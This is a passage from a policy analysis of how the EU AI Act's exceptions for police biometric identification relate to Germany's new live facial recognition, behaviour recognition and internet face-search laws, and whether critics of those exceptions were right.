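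The organisers had partly anticipated this. They asked for a law that would build on existing data protection rules without weakening them, and pointed out that those rules already left member states free to permit mass surveillance. An EU law with exceptions might still be better than none in a country whose government wanted the cameras. The risk was greater for Germany, which had no law allowing the police to use live facial recognition, but a clause letting member states adopt stricter rules would largely remove it.

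### Who persuaded whom

Reclaim Your Face has considerable political support despite the failed petition. In June 2021, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, called for a general ban on the automated recognition of human features in publicly accessible spaces. The ban they proposed in their joint opinion on the Commission's draft AI law would cover faces, gait, voices and other bodily or behavioural signals, in any context. The opinion was not binding, but it made the campaigners' demand much harder to dismiss as unrealistic.

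The campaign lists the opinion among its successes, but there is no evidence that its campaigning led to it. If anything, the Supervisor seems to have influenced the campaign. The petition's annex, which the organisers wrote before collecting signatures, already quotes the Supervisor calling for a halt to automated recognition in public spaces, with almost the same list of faces, gait, fingerprints and voices as the opinion.

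The November 2021 coalition agreement between Germany's Social Democrats, Greens and liberal FDP promised to rule out biometric recognition in public spaces under European law and rejected the use of biometric recording for surveillance. In Reclaim Your Face's *SUCCESS! New German government calls for European ban on biometric mass surveillance* (2021), Matthias Marx, a spokesman for the Chaos Computer Club, called this a great achievement for the campaign.

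Two of the three parties held this position before Reclaim Your Face existed. On 24 January 2020, the FDP politician Konstantin Kuhle said that Germany must not use facial recognition (FDP, *Mehr Überwachung führt nicht zu mehr Sicherheit*, 2020). Five days later, von Notz, Mihalic and colleagues proposed on behalf of the Greens that the Bundestag reject facial recognition in public spaces (*Freiheit und Rechtsstaatlichkeit erhalten*, 2020). The German alliance had launched earlier that month and may have encouraged them, but the alliance and both parties were reacting to the same plan for the stations.

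The campaign is more likely to have influenced the Social Democrats, who had governed alongside the minister behind that plan. Their youth organisation supported Reclaim Your Face, which would have given the campaigners access to the party, but nothing shows that this changed the negotiators' minds.

The link is somewhat clearer in the European Parliament, where the campaigners lobbied members directly. According to Reclaim Your Face's *61 MEPs urge the EU to ban biometric mass surveillance!* (2021), 61 members wrote to the Commission in April 2021 opposing biometric mass surveillance. That October, a majority of Parliament voted for a non-binding report that called for a ban on police processing of biometric data that leads to mass surveillance in public spaces. Greens/EFA's *Europäisches Parlament stimmt für Verbot biometrischer Massenüberwachung* (2021) adds that the report demanded an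 end to EU funding for such technology, as the petition's annex had.

The German promise did not last. The government's data protection bill still contained no ban when the Bundestag held its hearing in 2024. Digitale Gesellschaft's *Es werden alle überwacht* (2025) points out that the same coalition also planned to let the authorities search the internet for people's faces, and that its successor took up similar plans.

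## What does the AI Act let police do, and were its critics right about the exceptions?

The EU banned live facial recognition by police in public spaces, but with exceptions. The European Commission had proposed this in April 2021 in its draft of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. According to the FIREU Newsletter, a German publication on EU law, critics, including the European Parliament, concentrated on this part of the draft. In June 2023 Parliament voted to remove every exception for real-time identification. Its version would have allowed police to search recordings only for serious crimes and with a judge's permission.

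The national governments wanted the exceptions, and the December 2023 compromise restored them. The text kept changing after the negotiators announced the deal. In Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an ‘attack on civil rights’*, the liberal member of Parliament Svenja Hahn complains that police could now search recordings without court approval, which the negotiators had not agreed to in December. Pirate Party member Patrick Breyer's press release *AI Act threatens to make facial surveillance commonplace in Europe* says the announced limit to serious crimes had also disappeared. Parliament adopted the Act anyway on 13 March 2024.

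The prohibitions took effect on 2 February 2025. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, which include retrospective identification, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The proposal did not change the date of the prohibitions.

### Three purposes and a judge

Article 5(1)(h) forbids police to use real-time identification in publicly accessible spaces unless it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes. The first is searching for missing people and for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation. The second is preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. The third is finding a person suspected of one of 16 kinds of crime listed in an annex, such as murder, rape, drug trafficking and armed robbery, if national law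 allows a sentence of at least four years. Ordinary theft is not on the list, although its maximum sentence in Germany, five years, would meet the four-year requirement.

Police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a person they are specifically looking for. They have to assess the effects on fundamental rights beforehand and register the system in an EU database. A court or an independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If it is refused, they must stop and delete the data. Nobody may base a decision that harms a person solely on the software's output.

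These are real restrictions, but they don't meet the campaigners' main objection, because even an approved search scans everyone who walks past.

Police can use the exceptions only if their country passes a law allowing it. That law may be narrower than the Act, and a country may also choose not to pass one. This answers Lilian Edwards's worry that an EU rule could weaken stricter national protection. Germany could have kept live recognition out of its police laws entirely.

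### Recordings, scraped photographs and spies

The rules for searching recordings are much looser than those for real-time identification. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024), a legal analysis subtitled "Much ado about nothing?", starts from this difference. Under Article 26(10), police who search recordings for a suspect or a convicted person need approval from a court or an administrative authority, which they can request up to 48 hours afterwards. They need no approval when they first identify a possible suspect from objective facts connected with the crime. These searches are allowed for any criminal offence. Hahn was therefore right that a court need not be involved, though some authority usually has to approve the search.

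The search must still be linked to a crime, a criminal case, a real threat of a crime or a particular missing person. If an officer in Ulm identified people who had only attended a demonstration, as alleged, that would be hard to reconcile with this condition.

The Act treats identification after a short delay as real-time, so police can't avoid the ban by waiting a few seconds. But they could record a square all day and search the recording that evening. That would be too late to stop an attack, but it would tell them just as much about who had been there. If the harm is the loss of anonymity in public, it is hard to see why the evening search should need so much less justification.

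Article 5(1)(e) separately bans AI systems that build or extend face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or surveillance cameras. The ban has no exception for the police.

The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security. Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions* reports that this exemption worried critics before the prohibitions took effect. It could soon matter in Germany, where the interior ministry published a draft law in July 2026 that would give the domestic intelligence service access to surveillance systems, according to Schwarzbeck. The draft would also let the domestic and foreign intelligence services search the internet for faces.

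### An invitation or a limit

On the day of the vote in Parliament, Humanistische Union's *Offener Brief* (2024), an open letter to the members of the Bundestag, warned that the exceptions would invite authorities across Europe to expand public surveillance, and called for a ban on remote biometric identification. EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024) also warned that the exceptions might legitimise the systems the Act was supposed to prohibit. Beckedahl does not seem to have written about the exceptions.

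Defenders of the Act could reply that it only restricts police powers. Before 2025, no EU law specifically prohibited police from scanning faces in a station, so a government could have gone further than the exceptions now allow, subject to data protection law and its own constitution. At a Science Media Center press briefing (2024), one expert called the Act an imperfect compromise but better than no rules, partly because it sets minimum standards for remote identification and allows stricter ones.

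This is legally correct, but the critics were predicting a political effect. A minister who proposes live facial recognition can now point out that the EU has considered the matter and found three uses acceptable. Germany is a reasonable place to test the prediction because it had no law permitting live recognition when the European Parliament adopted the Act.

| German measure | Status | Basis under the AI Act |
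|---|---|---|
| Covert use by police in Saxony and Berlin | Public since 2024 | Neither; it came before the prohibitions |
| Live recognition around Frankfurt's main station | Running since summer 2025 | Real-time exceptions |
| Live recognition by the Federal Police | Approved in September 2026 | Real-time exceptions |
| Behaviour recognition by the Federal Police | Approved in September 2026 | Neither |
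| Matching faces against internet images | Government bills of April 2026 | Retrospective use, if the scraping ban permits it |
| Live recognition against terrorism in Baden-Württemberg | Minister's proposal of August 2026 | Real-time exceptions |

The first row is evidence against the critics' explanation. A Bundestag motion for a ban cites a report that Saxony's police had admitted using facial recognition in 21 investigations, and police in Berlin had used it too. Both forces did so without telling the public or waiting for a European exception.

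Frankfurt fits the prediction better. The motion calls its system the first regular use of remote biometric identification in Germany and says that it opened the way for more. The prohibition was already in force when the system started, so the system can be lawful only under one of the exceptions. Hamburg followed a few weeks later with software that recognises behaviour, and by July 2026 Berlin and two cities in Baden-Württemberg were preparing their own systems. Schwarzbeck expects the Baden-Württemberg cities to combine face and behaviour recognition.

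### What the Federal Police may now do

The Bundestag voted for a new Federal Police law on 10 July 2026. The law covers identification as well as behaviour recognition, and taz headlined its report *Bundestag beschließt Live-Gesichtserkennung* (2026), or "Bundestag approves live facial recognition". The law needed an absolute majority of all members, which it got only at the second attempt, on 25 September, according to n-tv's *Bundespolizei bekommt neue Befugnisse* (2026). The Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, agreed the same day, as Rhein-Zeitung's *Neue Befugnisse für Bundespolizei* (2026) reports. The September vote was on the version amended by the interior committee, according to Hausding's *Schlussabstimmung über die Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes* (2026), and the committee had added both kinds of recognition.

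Section 31a, as set out in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Innenausschusses* (2026), allows software to look for movements that suggest a crime, for weapons, and for people who seem to need help, such as someone lying on the tracks. If an officer decides there is a danger, the system can mark the person and follow them through the camera footage. It may not use biometric data that could identify anyone, so the AI Act's rules on identification do not apply.

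During the debate, Clara Bünger, a member for the Left party, described an angry passenger who paces the platform because her train is two hours late, and whom the software mistakes for a pickpocket. Government members jeered, according to DW's *Germany massively expands federal police powers* (2026). But the committee explained that the software may analyse how long people stay in one place, because suicidal people sometimes linger at dangerous spots. A waiting passenger could well set off an alarm this way, though an officer would have to look at the pictures before anything else happened.

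Section 31b lets the police use live facial recognition to search for people who pose an urgent danger to someone's life or to the security of the state, and for people who are likely to commit a terrorist offence. They may also search for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and for missing people whose life or health is in serious danger. A judge has to approve the search and name the place. The approval lasts at most 72 hours, but the judge can keep renewing it while the conditions still hold. In an emergency, senior police officials can order a search themselves, but the order lapses unless a court confirms it within 24 hours.

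Two trained officers must check each match separately, or one if there is no time. This is a better safeguard than the single officer at the monitor whom the ministry had in mind after the Südkreuz trial. The police must also record the number of false alarms, and after two years a scientific institution will help evaluate the system's effectiveness and its impact on fundamental rights. The system may search only live pictures and may not be connected to other databases.

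In most respects this is narrower than the AI Act allows. The law leaves out the third purpose, so the Federal Police cannot use live recognition to find a fugitive murderer unless he poses a new danger. It is also much more restrictive than the permanent watch list of about 600 Islamists that the Federal Police had in mind in 2018. If each of them needed a separate order, renewed every three days, judges would issue about 73,000 orders a year.

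The German law may go further than the AI Act on one point. The Act's second purpose covers terrorist attacks and threats to life or physical safety, while the German law also mentions dangers to the existence or security of the federation or a state. Espionage or sabotage could endanger a state's security without endangering anyone's life. The Greens argued in committee that the new powers were in tension with the Act, and that objection seems strongest against this clause.

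### Did the exceptions cause this?

The committee's explanation quotes the Act's three purposes and says that the law uses the possibility European law has opened. The drafters evidently did treat the exceptions as a list of options. The Christian Democrats, who are in coalition with the Social Democrats, told the committee that the law could set the direction for the states' police laws. Manuel Hagel's proposal for Baden-Württemberg, made a month later, also falls under one of the Act's three purposes.

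However, the interior ministry had wanted facial recognition at stations in early 2020, more than a year before the Commission published its draft, so it didn't need to get the idea from Brussels. The Act probably changed the form of the proposal, since the judge's order, the 24-hour rule and the duty to notify regulators all follow the Act's requirements. The critics were right that Germany would use the exceptions, which it did within about two and a half years of the open letter. They have a weaker case that Germany would have had less surveillance without the AI Act. It would have had less under the complete ban that Parliament wanted in 2023, which was the alternative the critics were defending.

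The coalition parties added both powers days before the July vote. The committee had heard experts on the original bill in January, so there was no public hearing on live recognition. Michael Kolain, head of policy at the centre Beckedahl founded, told DW that the parties had not even asked the data protection commissioner. He called the law a breach of the dam that more or less suspends anonymity in public. Like Beckedahl in 2021, he complained that the ministry answers each court ruling with minimal changes.

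Markus Thiel, a professor of public law at the German Police University, told DW that such criticism was partly justified but also something of a reflex. He considers the new powers basically unproblematic if the law is well written. The text of section 31b, taken alone, gives his view reasonable support. "Suspends anonymity" is too strong for a power that requires a judge's approval, a named place and a time limit, although it fairly describes what happens to travellers while a search is running.

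In the July debate the interior ministry also argued that real-time detection would protect freedom rather than threaten it. Its speech, published by the Bundesregierung (2026), called stations and airports axes of freedom, since people cannot be free if they cannot travel, and said that such detection would keep them safe. The Bundestag committee's accompanying resolution cites more than 5,600 violent offences at stations and on trains in 2025, as well as theft, robbery and vandalism. Live face recognition will do little about any of these, because the law does not allow police to use it to look for thieves, vandals or most violent offenders. Behaviour recognition might help more. If the public judges face recognition by the crime figures, it will look like a failure, and someone will probably propose allowing it for more offences. The AI Act would permit adding robbery by armed or organised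 offenders, but not theft or vandalism.

### Searching the internet for a face

On 29 April 2026, the federal government presented a further set of bills that would let police compare a suspect's face with pictures on the internet. According to AlgorithmWatch (2026), the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police could use these powers to prevent dangers, and investigators could use them to solve crimes. Investigators could search for witnesses as well as suspects. The migration office could check the identity of asylum seekers who have no valid passport. According to one of the bills, printed by the Deutscher Bundestag, asylum law already had a rule on this, which the package would align with the new police powers.

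Schwarzbeck still described the search engine as a plan in July 2026. In *KI für alle*, an overview of new police laws that September, Jennissen (2026) counts the search engine among a wave of federal and state measures and says it would turn the internet into a police database.

Whether the police can do this lawfully depends on whether they can search the internet without first building a database. If there were a billion pictures to search and a computer needed a tenth of a second to download and process each, one search would take a single computer about three years, and a thousand computers more than a day. The police would have to start again for the next suspect. It is more practical to collect the pictures in advance and store their templates, as PimEyes does, but that creates a face database, and Article 5(1)(e) forbids building one by indiscriminate scraping.

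In a 2025 report for AlgorithmWatch, Dirk Lewandowski, a search engine researcher in Hamburg, found no workable way to make the internet's freely available pictures searchable by face without a database. If he is right, police can't lawfully run such a search under a law that permits it but doesn't mention the database.

The government's supporters have two possible ways around the ban. According to the research service of the Bundestag (2025), the ban has separate conditions that someone must create or extend a database, do so by untargeted scraping, and use an AI system. Police could search only a few websites and argue that this is targeted, which might be lawful but would find far fewer people. Or they could use a database that a private company has already built, since the ban is aimed at systems that create or extend databases and does not expressly mention searching an existing one.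 This would be odd, because the police would depend on companies whose practice European data protection authorities consider illegal.

The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF, 2025) says Berlin's 2025 police bill left both the database and the commercial route open. The organisation considers both incompatible with the AI Act and with the right to informational self-determination. It adds that anyone who attends a demonstration would have to expect police to run press photographs of it through the software. Police could do this without a camera at the demonstration or an exception for real-time identification.
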